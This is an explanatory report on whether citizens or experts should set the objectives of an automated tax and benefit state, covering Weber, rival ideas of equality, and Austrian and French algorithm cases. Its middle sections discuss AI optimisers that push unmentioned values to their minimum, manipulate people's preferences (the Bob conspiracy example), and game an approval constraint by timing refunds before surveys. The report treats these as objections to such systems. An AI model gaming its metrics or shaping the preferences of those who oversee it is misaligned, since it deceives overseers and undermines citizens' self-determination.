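# Who should set the goals of an automated state: public deliberation about equality or specification by experts

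## What an automated state is and who normally sets its goals

An automated state is one in which software carries out a large part of tax and benefit administration and, in some versions, also chooses the rules. Governments already use programs to work out tax bills, and researchers have built AI systems that design tax policy. Software that designs policy needs a goal from outside. Officials could instruct the same program to raise as much revenue as possible, to narrow the gap between high and low incomes, or to make the poorest households as well off as they can be. Each instruction would lead to a different tax system, and the program can't determine which one is right, so somebody has to decide. That could be citizens, after public discussion, or the officials, economists and engineers who build and run the system.

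A goal of this sort is a normative end, meaning one that a policy serves because people believe it is right. Reducing inequality is such an end, and it is hard to specify for a computer because people who say they favour equality want different things.

### Automating a task and optimising a policy

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, distinguish two ways a government can use AI. In the first, a system takes over a routine task. Suppose the law taxes income above 12,000 a year at 20 per cent. For someone who earns 30,000, the program subtracts 12,000, takes 20 per cent of the remaining 18,000 and issues a bill for 3,600. The legislature chose the rate and the threshold, and the program can apply them without any record of the legislature's reasons.

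In the second use, which they call optimisation, the rate and the threshold are the unknowns. The system tries one combination, estimates or observes its effects on earnings and revenue, scores the result, and moves towards combinations that score better. The scoring formula is called the objective function. A constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, even to get a better score, such as a maximum tax rate of 60 per cent or a minimum revenue to pay for the schools. In symbols, the system looks for a policy *p* that makes *F*(*x*(*p*)) as large as possible while *p* and its results stay within the constraints, where *x*(*p*) stands for the outcomes of the policy and *F* for the objective function. Economics and statistics help a great deal with *x*, but *F* has to come from another source.

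Only what is included in the objective function or the constraints can influence the search. Mökander and Schroeder make this point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which decisions earn the highest score. A search for the narrowest income gap will not account for a loss of privacy unless someone includes privacy in the objective function or the constraints.

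Mökander and Schroeder also warn against drawing too sharp a line between the two uses, since a government that optimises its tax policy will probably automate the paperwork as well. Even automation alone reduces the discretion that officials who deal with the public have always had in applying the rules. The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram think that removing this discretion frees people from the arbitrary will of others and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. Mökander and Schroeder agree, but they add that uneven enforcement has so far softened the effect of formal laws, and that citizens might dislike the rules if every one were applied to the letter.

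### Weber on means and ends

The idea that experts supply the methods for reaching a goal somebody else sets owes much to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Weber described modern history as a process of rationalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber explains this as a drive towards a world that people can master by calculation. Tax offices fit this description well. Mökander and Schroeder treat AI in government as the latest stage of this process.

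Weber distinguished instrumental rationality from value rationality. People act with instrumental rationality when they work out which means will best achieve their purpose, taking side effects into account. They act with value rationality when they do something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever the result. One taxpayer declares every payment because a penalty would cost more than the tax saved. Another declares everything because he feels he owes a share to his fellow citizens, and would still do so if audits stopped. In an optimising system, the second taxpayer's conviction matters only for its effect on compliance rates.

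Weber separately argued, in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do". It can, however, estimate how likely a means is to achieve an end, and if the end is out of reach, people have a reason to reconsider it. It can trace the other consequences of pursuing the end, so that people learn what else they value they would have to give up. It can also identify the standards behind a demand and check whether they are consistent. For example, economists can estimate how much revenue a higher top tax rate would raise and how much work or investment it would discourage, but whoever has to act must decide whether the exchange is worth making.

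Weber thought that even on practical matters such as poor relief and factory inspection, where everyone seems to agree about the goal and disagree only about technique, the agreement was often an illusion. He thought it vanished once the discussion moved on to wider questions of economic and social policy. He also argued that, from a scientific point of view, a compromise is no truer than the most extreme party programme. So if a designer plans to average citizens' opinions about equality and feed the result to a machine, somebody still has to choose that procedure and defend it, though it may be fair.

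In his later lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber observed that technicians also face hard choices, but usually receive the most important element, the goal, from others. Doctors practise medicine on the assumption that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, without asking whether life is worth living. A tax optimiser is in much the same position, since others choose the goal it pursues.

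Weber also made a stronger claim that is easier to doubt, that ultimate values conflict irreconcilably and judging their validity is a matter of faith. If so, citizens who disagree about equality might as well vote without discussing it. But people sometimes revise their view of fairness when they see what it implies, and Weber's own test of consistency gives them one way to do so. His narrower claim, that evidence about effects does not by itself determine a goal, holds even if moral argument can make progress, and it is enough to make the choice of goal a separate question.

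The division between means and ends is not entirely clean, since people may object to a means as well as to an end. Weber recognized that a person may feel bound to reject the only means of reaching an end, and must then either accept that means or give up the end. A tax authority that read every bank transaction might narrow income gaps considerably, but citizens who wanted narrower gaps could still reject that method. In an automated system, their refusal would have to take the form of a constraint.

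### What people mean by equality

Suppose that three tax policies would leave households with the following yearly incomes after tax, in thousands (the figures are invented). Under policy A, the rates are so steep that people earn less, which leaves less to share out. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, towards 1, where one person has everything.

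| Policy | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 20 | 26 | 0.13 |
| B | 18 | 28 | 50 | 0.22 |
| C | 15 | 35 | 70 | 0.31 |

Someone who wants only equal outcomes should pick A, which has the smallest gaps, although every group is poorer than under B. That strikes many people as perverse, and some of them conclude that they never cared about gaps as such. In the lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that aiming for equality and giving priority to the worse off are different ideas. Priority for the worst off, in its strictest form, favors B, where the poorest third is best off. The American philosopher John Rawls defended a rule of this type in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which shaped the modern debate. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the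 least advantaged.

On a third view, all that matters is that everyone has enough. If 15 is enough, policy A fails, B and C both pass, and there is no further reason on this view to prefer one to the other. If the threshold is 18, only B passes.

Other ideas of equality depend on facts that the table leaves out. Equality of opportunity concerns how households came to be in one third or another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts where people start in life with how their lives turn out. In Rawls's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their family background. Policy C combined with good schools and a heavy inheritance tax might do better by this standard than policy A without them. The ideal is popular, perhaps because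 it leaves so much open. Navin (2017), in *Equality of opportunity*, finds support for it across the political spectrum, but also disagreement about what people should have the opportunity to get.

Equality of capabilities means equal freedom to do and be the things that people have reason to value. Income is a poor guide to it, since a person who needs expensive medicine may be able to do less with an income of 18,000 than a healthy neighbour can with 15,000. Capability theorists have to say which freedoms count, and critics accuse them of deciding for other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists answer that a deliberative political procedure should select these freedoms.

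Another kind of equality is equal standing, which philosophers call relational equality. It holds that citizens should treat one another as equals, without domination or stigma. It can conflict with equality of income in the design of a single benefit. Paying only the poorest may narrow income gaps at the lowest cost, but it requires inspectors to examine claimants' bank accounts and living arrangements. Paying everyone costs more but singles nobody out. Relational egalitarians worry about this scrutiny of the poor, which a Gini coefficient does not measure.

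People who agree to consider only money must still choose how to measure inequality. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that inequality can rise on one measure and fall on another, and that no measure has strong support from common sense. If every income in the table doubled, the Gini coefficients would stay the same, but the gap in money between the richest and the poorest third would double. People must also decide whom to count, and egalitarians disagree about whether their obligations stop at the border. In practice, the available data may favor measuring what people have, since governments keep better records of that than of what people are able to do with it, as Mökander and Schroeder note.

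### Who sets the goal, and why a formula makes it harder

In a democracy, the elected legislature usually sets an automated state's goals by passing the tax and benefit laws. Officials and experts also set goals, often without calling it that, when they decide what a law leaves open. This report uses the term "technocratic specification" for cases where officials, economists or engineers set a system's objective function and constraints.

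Citizens can also decide directly. They may vote in a referendum, with or without much discussion beforehand. Public deliberation is more demanding because citizens hear evidence and exchange reasons before reaching a judgment. A whole electorate can hardly do this together, so governments and foundations sometimes convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population. These methods can be combined. For example, a mini-public might recommend an aim, which a legislature then adopts and a ministry turns into numbers.

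Legislatures have been able to pass laws without agreeing on a goal. Even supporters of the welfare state disagree about its purpose, as Heath shows in *Three Normative Models of the Welfare State*. Some think it exists to make market outcomes less unequal. Others think it exists to keep certain goods, such as health care, from becoming commodities. A third group, which includes Heath, thinks it exists to correct market failures, cases in which markets work inefficiently. Members of all three groups can vote for the same bill. Heath adds that a programme may begin for reasons unrelated to any moral purpose and survive because it has acquired defenders.

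Someone would have to tell an optimising system which of these purposes to serve, and the choice would change its recommendations. Heath observes, for example, that the benefits of subsidised university places go disproportionately to the better off. A system designed only to narrow income gaps would therefore tend to cut the subsidy, while one designed to keep education out of the market would leave it unchanged.

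Mökander and Schroeder count this pressure to be explicit as a gain for democracy, because citizens can inspect and dispute a goal that is written down. That seems right, provided the government publishes the formula and somebody explains it in terms other people can follow. But being explicit also loses a benefit of vague wording, which lets parties with different ideas of fairness pass a law together.

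A statute's wording can leave open which of the invented policies above the system will choose. Suppose a statute orders the tax authority to "give priority to the worst off". If the system counts only the poorest third, it will choose B. If it counts everyone, but counts an extra unit of income half as much for a person with twice the income, it will choose C. Both readings give priority to the worst off, as the statute requires, so whoever enters the number decides between B and C.

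## A thought experiment: a tax system told to reduce inequality

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country whose citizens and parties broadly agree that economic inequality should fall and disagree only about how. The government hands the problem to a learning system, which applies different tax rules to different people, observes what they earn and pay, and keeps revising the tax code. Mökander and Schroeder don't recommend such a system, but want to find out what would be troubling about it if it worked.

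Governments already run tax experiments, but a result from one group in one year may not hold for another. The imagined system avoids this problem by experimenting on the same population it taxes. It might raise the top rate from 45 to 50 per cent for a sample of high earners. If incomes in the sample hold up and the extra revenue reduces inequality, the system extends the new rate to other high earners and tries 52 per cent on a fresh sample. It keeps experimenting because jobs, prices and habits keep changing. The AI Economist, a research system, tests its taxes in simulation, but this system would put every revision into force.

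### Three choices before the start

Policymakers must first write the objective function. Mökander and Schroeder call this the goal function and expect it to combine several measures, such as the Gini coefficient for incomes and the Palma ratio for wealth. The Palma ratio divides the share held by the richest tenth by the share held by the poorest 40 per cent. If the state moves money from a household in the upper middle to one in the exact middle, the Gini coefficient falls but the Palma ratio doesn't change, because neither household belongs to the groups it compares. A transfer from the fourth-poorest tenth to the poorest tenth also leaves the Palma ratio unchanged, so neither transfer would help a system minimise it.

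Combining measures requires weights. With one measure for income and one for wealth, the system would maximise

*F* = −(*a* × income inequality + *b* × wealth inequality),

and somebody has to choose *a* and *b*. A retired couple with a small pension and a valuable house might receive a tax credit if *a* is large and a bill for the house if *b* is large. The consensus that the thought experiment assumes covers the words "reduce inequality", and people who agreed on those words could easily disagree about this couple.

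Policymakers then decide which parts of tax policy the system may change: the base (what the state taxes), rates, exemptions or credits. Mökander and Schroeder see good reasons to limit these powers, since each one is another way to cause unintended harm. If the system controlled exemptions, for example, it would probably abolish tax relief on charitable gifts wherever the relief went mainly to people with high incomes, regardless of the effect on charities, unless its goal also included protecting them.

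The remaining choice is what data the system uses. It needs records of individuals' income, wealth, attitudes and behaviour, because national averages don't show how particular people respond to particular rules. Mökander and Schroeder think this would require every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a central database, a condition even Sweden does not meet. Such data collection would also conflict with privacy law, as the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI did when it linked personal data from several sources.

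### What the goal leaves out

The search ignores whatever the goal function and the constraints omit, and in some conditions this does severe damage to the omitted things. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about *L* features of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. They proved that if the machine's search settles on a final state, every feature the goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to improve a feature that the goal mentions, and get a higher score, so the search would not have settled yet.

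For taxes, this means that if home inspections uncover even a little hidden income, a system that ignores privacy will keep adding inspections as long as they narrow the gap. The theorem depends on the features competing for the same resources. Some would not compete, and narrower gaps might even improve a few things that nobody thought to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that, in theory, the person can fix the problem by revising the goal at intervals as the results come in. A legislature could do that if it kept the power to change the formula.

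A pure inequality goal ignores how much income people have, among other things, so policy A from the earlier table, where the poorest third have 14,000 a year, scores better than policy B, where everyone has more. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better off worse off without helping anyone else. Mökander and Schroeder say the goal function would need some constraint against it, and they suggest maximin, the strict priority for the worst off associated with Rawls.

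Levelling down already happens in machine learning. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examined methods that make a program perform equally well for different demographic groups. Many of these methods achieve this partly by making the program worse for the group it served best, with no gain for the others. In cancer screening, that means missing more cancers in that group. Mittelstadt and his co-authors blame the practice of measuring fairness only as the gap between groups, and propose a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group.

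A minimum income would be the equivalent in a tax system, but it works differently from maximin. Suppose a fourth policy, D, gives the three groups 17,000, 25,000 and 39,000, for a Gini coefficient of 0.18. With a floor of 15,000, the system rejects A and then chooses D over B because D has smaller gaps. Yet all three groups are poorer under D than under B, so the floor limits levelling down without preventing it. Maximin chooses B, but if the state enforces it strictly, the Gini coefficient can only break ties between policies that are equally good for the poorest. The goal that everyone agreed on then hardly affects the choice of policy. Choosing a safeguard therefore also involves choosing between ideas of equality.

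### Competing values and obligations between citizens

Better engineering can reduce many of the harms that AI causes in government, such as biased predictions and leaks of personal data. Mökander and Schroeder raise three objections that would remain even if the tax system made no mistakes. They add that engineering may worsen the problems they object to, since it usually means more measurement and control.

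One objection is that a system pursuing only equality would shut out competing political values, above all individual freedom. Its designers could add freedom to the formula, but this approach helps only with values that someone can measure and is willing to weigh against the others in advance. Parliaments can protect privacy in one bill and restrict it in the next without ever fixing how much it counts against other values. Still, every tax law sacrifices something, and a government could add constraints or revise the goal after complaints. The objection is strong if the goal is narrow and nobody may reopen it, but much weaker if the legislature reviews the goal every few years.

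Mökander and Schroeder also argue that the system would override citizens' sense of their obligations to each other. Many people regard taxes as their contribution to society. The system would treat taxpayers as sources of revenue and learn how much it could extract from each group, which conflicts with Immanuel Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. Ordinary tax offices already do some of this when they estimate how people will react to a higher rate. Mökander and Schroeder also concede that taxation is only one part of life, so citizens could still value one another in other parts.

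The objection is strongest where the system can tell taxpayers apart. Suppose the data show that conscientious people keep working and declaring their income at tax rates that would lead others to cut their hours or hide money. Taxing conscientious people more would then raise revenue with little loss of work or increase in evasion, but it would penalise the sense of obligation that makes taxes easy to collect. Requiring people in the same circumstances to pay the same tax would prevent this, but it would also rule out many of the experiments from which the system learns.

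### When the system shapes the ends it serves

The third objection is that the system would undermine people's understanding of themselves as self-determining. Weber's division leaves the choice of ends to people, but Mökander and Schroeder point out that a system that shapes citizens' preferences in effect shapes the ends too. Their design includes this from the beginning, since the system would use what it learns to bring people's attitudes into line with the policy. They cite research showing that voters often oppose tax changes that would benefit them.

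The system could change citizens' attitudes towards taxes even if no official wanted it to. Existing tax systems already do this. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Steinmo and D'Attoma, who found that people obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules are clear and consistently applied. Swedes can file most returns with a tap on a phone, while Americans struggle with their forms and suspect that others are getting better deals. If a learning system found a change that made people more willing to pay, it could raise rates without discouraging as much work, and so reduce inequality further. The change would improve its score even though its goal function doesn't include attitudes. When the legislature later asked whether citizens still supported the goal, their answer would partly reflect the system's influence on them.

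An obvious democratic safeguard could make this worse. Suppose that 55 per cent of citizens support the goal at the start, and parliament requires the system to keep support above half. The system now has an incentive to influence support directly. It might find that paying refunds shortly before the annual survey raises reported support. If 75 per cent approve ten years later, the figure would not show whether people had come to like living in a more equal country or the refunds had swayed their answers.

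Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. In their version, the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up how Bob feels at each moment, converting him comes out ahead from the third step, so it is the best policy over any period at least that long.

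Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents that conversion, but if a person began as a believer, the system would pull him back whenever he started to change his mind. A tax system that followed this rule would hold a country to the idea of equality it had in the founding year. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, including the person's final preferences and those they would have developed without the machine. Every rule either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing. The most careful rule allows an action only if all the person's possible selves would prefer the result to inaction.

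These rules are hard to apply to taxation. Carroll and his co-authors measure influence against what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, but a state always has some tax system, and the old one shaped attitudes too. Another possible safeguard is to shorten the period over which the system counts results. A system that counted only one year of results would gain little from slow changes of opinion, but it would also ignore policies that take a generation to reduce inequality, such as inheritance taxes.

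Many institutions deliberately influence what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the examples of schools that encourage fairness and tolerance and health services that discourage smoking. They also review evidence that asking people for their preferences can change the answer, so even a neutral survey has some effect. A rule that the state must never influence what people want would therefore be too simple. Another suggestion is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. That would help with a voter who opposes an inheritance tax because he wrongly thinks he would have to pay it. But according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this approach leaves open what a system should do when someone's values change, and not just their beliefs.

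The influence in the tax case seems objectionable because nobody need ever have stated or defended it, whereas parents can read a school's curriculum and complain about it. A learning system could discover by trial and error that it helps to send the refund before the survey, and officials might see only that support was high. Mökander and Schroeder suggest making such technology subject to democratic acceptance, although they note that outvoted citizens may experience majority rule as one more impersonal force. Acceptance also depends on the preferences the system may have influenced. Keeping approval ratings out of the system's goal and constraints, and having people outside the tax authority organise the votes on the goal, would remove the direct incentive to influence those preferences, though some influence would remain, as it does under any tax code.

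### Arbitrary officials and harsh rules

Despite these worries, there is a case for automation based on freedom. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) starts from the republican idea that a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere with their choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Officials with discretion have a little of this power. A claimant whose benefit depends on a caseworker's judgment has reason to be polite and grateful, whatever their legal rights. If a program makes the decision instead, the claimant no longer needs to please anyone, because a program has no will.

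Critics can reply that the program merely transmits the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept that this can happen. They say automation reduces domination only if the people's representatives, or those they appoint, introduce the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone could accept. In their view, even an imperfect system has the advantage that people know the rules in advance and can plan their lives around them.

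Automation has this advantage, but continuous optimisation largely removes it. If the tax code changes whenever the system learns something, taxpayers cannot plan around it, and two neighbours with the same income may owe different amounts because they are in different experimental groups. Choosing the groups by lottery would at least prevent favouritism, but a defence of stable, general rules still does not apply to a system that keeps changing them.

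Officials' discretion is useful even when the rules are stable. Mökander and Schroeder reply that uneven enforcement has softened the effect of harsh laws, which implies that strict automation would reveal how harsh some of them are. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and give a whole agency the same moral disposition, where a claimant might once have found a more sympathetic official. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, adds that programs which rely on statistical regularities handle unusual cases badly, and argues that AI should support officials rather than replace them. Discretion is unlikely to soften laws fairly, though, since an official who can bend a rule for a struggling family can also refuse to bend it for a family he dislikes.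 It would be better for the legislature to soften the rule for everyone, and automation might push it to do so.

Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about replacing officials with programs. People can blame or resent an official who treats them badly, and the official may feel it. They cannot sensibly resent a program, and its designers can say they never foresaw the case. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that being able to judge those who judge us is part of what makes a democratic community, but they are not sure how much of this ability a community needs to be democratic.

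### Whether people debate a published formula

Mökander and Schroeder claim that optimisation exposes a government's ends to dispute. This benefit assumes that citizens can discuss those ends even if the technical details are beyond them. Boston Review (2024) attributes a similar idea to Simons, who argues that institutions must make intentional choices when they use algorithms, which brings politics into decisions that had looked neutral. Neither argument establishes that the debate will take place, or that it will be about the ends. Two European benefit systems provide some evidence on this, although they make predictions about individuals rather than design policy.

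In October 2018 Austria's public employment service announced a program that would sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. The service planned to spend most on people with middling prospects and less on those with very good or very poor ones, because it believed expensive training made little difference to either group. The developer published an example of the formula, in which being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14. In this kind of model, that lowers a 50 per cent chance of finding work to about 47 per cent. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes the heated public debate that followed, with questions from a member of parliament, the ombudsman board, the equal treatment body and a digital rights group. The head of the service replied that the number reflected the harsh reality of the labour market.

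So people did debate the formula, but most of the full system's 96 models were unpublished. The debate was mainly about discrimination, secrecy and the lack of any appeal, and less about whether an employment service should spend less on the people with the worst prospects. The coefficient was also a poor guide to what the system would do. When Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) tested the model, it misclassified more than 30 per cent of job seekers and tended to place women wrongly in the group with good prospects, not in the group with poor prospects as critics had expected. The group with good prospects was also due to receive less help, so women could still have lost support.

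The dispute ended without a decision about the program's aim. The data protection authority banned the program in August 2020 for lack of a legal basis. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court found it lawful on 1 September 2025 because advisers could override its recommendations. By then the employment service had been required to delete the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the project was over.

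In France, the family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses a model to choose which claimants to check. Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining* gives the aim as finding the files most likely to contain large overpayments. Members of the agency's ethics committee asked why the model looked only for overpayments, when errors can also leave families with too little. According to the minutes (Cnaf 2025), the agency replied that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90 per cent of underpayments but only 40 per cent of overpayments. This explains where checks would find the most uncorrected errors, but it doesn't settle whether the model's goal should give a euro missing from a poor family's budget the same weight as a euro the state has overpaid.

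Outside the committee where that exchange took place, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and other organisations had been challenging the model in France's highest administrative court since October 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the agency had refused to disclose the code in use until it published the current version on 15 January 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that five days later the agency was still defending secrecy in its written arguments and did not mention the release. Cnaf (2025) recorded in November that an ethics working group had urged the agency to explain the model's objectives in terms that claimants could understand. Publishing the code gave campaigners, lawyers and specialists more to work with, but most of the families whose files it scores would need that explanation before they could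 take part in the debate.

In both countries the agency chose the aim before there was any argument about it. Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country whose citizens agree on the aim from the outset, though they call such agreement highly unlikely. A real government building their system would have to choose between the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio, or between a minimum income and maximin, while its citizens still disagreed, and the thought experiment does not show how.

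## The argument that citizens can judge goals without judging policy details

Most voters have never heard of the Gini coefficient or the Palma ratio, so a government choosing between these measures of inequality could leave the decision to economists. The usual argument for asking voters anyway is that people can judge what a tax system is for without knowing how it works. Mökander and Schroeder take this idea from the political scientist Sven Steinmo, who argues in *Taxation and Democracy* (1993) that few citizens understand tax policy, but everyone can understand the ends it should serve and join a discussion about them. This argument usually leads to a proposal called the ends and means division, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts choose how to reach them.

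Steinmo's remark does not get that far by itself. The full argument needs something like these premises:

1. Most citizens cannot judge the details of tax policy.
2. Most citizens can judge the ends that tax policy might serve.
3. No group can show everyone else that it judges ends better than they do.
4. People can settle on ends before they know what the means will cost.
5. Experts will pursue the ends that citizens choose, and citizens can find out if they don't.
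6. Those ends are definite enough to guide the choice of policy.

If all six claims are true, citizens should set the goal of an automated tax system and can leave the rest to specialists. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed this division between citizens and specialists in the most detail, in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), a conference paper that draws on the earlier book, starts from the principle that each citizen should have an equal say in setting society's overall aims.

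### What people know about taxes

There is strong evidence that people know little about tax policy. For *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva surveyed 2,784 US residents in early 2019 about the income tax and another 2,360 about the estate tax, a federal tax on what people leave when they die. Some average answers were far from correct.

| Question | Average answer | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
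| Top federal income tax rate | 31% | 37% |
| Top rate in the 1950s | 33% | 91% |
| Yearly income at which the top rate begins | $188,000 | $600,000 |
| Households in the top bracket | 20% | 0.73% |
| Households that pay no income tax | 25% | 44% |
| Households per 1,000 that pay the estate tax | 364 | 0.7 |

Offering people money for accurate answers made almost no difference, so carelessness does not explain these errors. An unusually uneducated sample does not explain them either, because nearly half the respondents had a college degree, compared with about a third of the population.

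People were roughly right about the estate tax's top rate but badly wrong about how many families pay it, which matters more for their opinions. Anyone who believes a third of families pay the tax has some reason to fear it. Stantcheva cites an experiment by Kuziemko and co-authors in which support for the tax rose sharply after people learned that only about one household in 1,000 pays it.

So a single sentence can correct an important mistake, and the first premise describes people's ordinary circumstances more than any lack of ability. Christiano likewise thinks law and economics are too extensive for most citizens to master alongside their own jobs, according to Ivanković (2015) in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*.

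### Whether people disagree about ends or about facts

Stantcheva's surveys suggest that people disagree about taxes mainly for reasons other than the effects they expect. She asked people how taxes change behaviour, who gains and loses, what is fair and how much they trust the government, then estimated how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans each belief could explain. If people disagreed mainly because they expected different effects, economists could settle much of the dispute and the second premise would matter less.

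For the income tax, trust in government accounted for 23 per cent of the gap. The parties' disagreements over whether inequality is a serious problem and whether high earners are entitled to keep their income each accounted for 21 per cent. The belief that higher taxes hurt the economy accounted for only 7 per cent. For the estate tax, that belief accounted for 4 per cent, and views about fairness and inequality for more than half.

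These are correlations, and Stantcheva warns that people may take their party's position first and find reasons for it afterwards. She therefore also ran an experiment in which randomly chosen groups watched a short video before answering the policy questions. One video, about two minutes long, showed how unequal incomes are and how a progressive income tax (one that takes a larger share from higher incomes) can narrow the gap. A second explained how taxes can discourage work and encourage evasion. A third combined the two and presented the choice as a balance of benefits and costs. A control group saw no video.

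The redistribution video raised support for progressive income taxes by about 23 per cent of the gap between the parties, and the combined video by about 18 per cent. The efficiency video had no significant effect on support, even though it increased by 27 percentage points the share of people who thought a tax increase would lead middle-class people to work less. The results were similar in the estate tax survey, where the redistribution and combined videos each closed about 30 per cent of the party gap. People answered the policy questions in the same survey as the videos, so the results don't show how long the changes last. But people did apply an idea of fairness to a policy after a few minutes of explanation, which is a good part of what the second premise requires.

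### People who dislike inequality and support tax cuts for the rich

An older study is harder to interpret. *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (Bartels, 2003) used the 2002 National Election Study. The survey's interviewers telephoned 1,511 Americans before the midterm election and reached 1,346 of them again afterwards. About three-quarters said the income gap between rich and poor had grown over the previous 20 years, and most of those people said this was bad. More than half of all respondents said the rich paid too little tax.

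Yet most of the people who regretted the growing gap supported President Bush's 2001 tax cut and the repeal of the estate tax. Bartels cites a projection that the 2001 and 2003 cuts together would lower the federal tax burden in 2010 by 25 per cent for the richest 1 per cent of taxpayers and by 10 per cent for the bottom 95 per cent. People's opinions of the cuts depended heavily on whether they thought their own taxes were too high. Whether they thought the rich paid too little made almost no difference, even to their views on repealing the estate tax.

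Bartels concluded in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005) that these people were not indifferent to inequality but had largely failed to connect it with public policy. Farrell's *Tax politics* (2005) summarises a finding that supports him. Better-informed voters were much more likely to be critical of the tax cuts, though the pattern for the estate tax was more complicated. If Bartels is right, the study supports the division between ends and means, because voters had an egalitarian aim but misjudged the policy, which the division would leave to someone else.

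But a person can regret inequality and still care more about lower taxes or economic growth. The questions on the income gap asked whether its widening was good or bad, not how much people would give up to reverse it. An official who read the answers as an instruction to minimise inequality would be pursuing a goal the public holds without knowing how much priority the public gives it.

Almost 30 per cent of respondents had noticed the growing gap but said they hadn't thought about whether it was good or bad. Bartels compares them with the people the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length about fairness, who she found too often "do not know what they want". A pollster who asks such people what society's aims should be will collect guesses. They may well be able to judge an end, but they need to be given an occasion to do so, and a discussion is a better one than a questionnaire.

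### Whether the same holds for AI

The economist Maximilian Kasy makes a similar claim about AI in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). He thinks citizens can govern AI without understanding how a neural network works, because most of the social problems come from the decision problem people give the system. That problem consists of what the system maximises, which data it uses and which choices it may make. Different learning methods will give roughly the same predictions on the same problem. In Kasy's account, Facebook's software did what its designers intended when it maximised engagement and profit, and the spread of misinformation harmed other people.

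This argument is persuasive for systems that make predictions. It is less persuasive for a system that designs a tax code, since a code that relies on inheritance tax can produce the same Gini coefficient as one that relies on taxing high salaries. Citizens who had approved the goal would still want to see the code. The Austrian job-seeker program is another reason for caution, since critics who saw a published coefficient expected the opposite error from the one researchers later found. People cannot tell how a system will treat them from its objective and data alone, so they also need to see its results.

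### Why the better educated should not choose the ends

Even if citizens can judge goals, some people may judge them better. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who doubts that voters are competent, says in *Values-Only Voting?* that political bias and the lack of incentive to think carefully affect people's views about values as much as their views about facts. He adds that many students in introductory philosophy classes cannot grasp the basic issues even when their grades depend on it.

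According to Prijić-Samaržija's *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (2015), Christiano argues that the public as a whole could not accept any test of moral competence. He doesn't claim that everyone is equally good at moral judgment. But if the well educated had more political power, many others would reasonably suspect that the arrangement gave more weight to the interests of the well educated. Stantcheva's surveys on taxation partly support this. College graduates favoured progressive taxes more than other people did, so giving them extra votes on the goal would move policy in a predictable direction, and people who lost money as a result could fairly complain.

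Judging goals also takes knowledge that a philosophy exam would not test. The American philosopher John Dewey remarked in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Similarly, a claimant who has gone through a benefit inspection knows something about equal standing that an economist may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, broad discussion also improves scrutiny of the moral ideas that guide decision-makers. These points don't show that the public is wise, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude it.

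### People learn what they want by seeing what it costs

The argument is weakest where it claims that people can choose their goals before considering how to reach them. Dewey attacked this claim in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) with a Charles Lamb story in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey reasoned that this would be sensible if people could value a goal without regard to what it takes to reach it.

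Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that administrators compare policies that differ a little, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for a policy that fits. In his view, they find out how much of one value they would give up for another by choosing between these policies.

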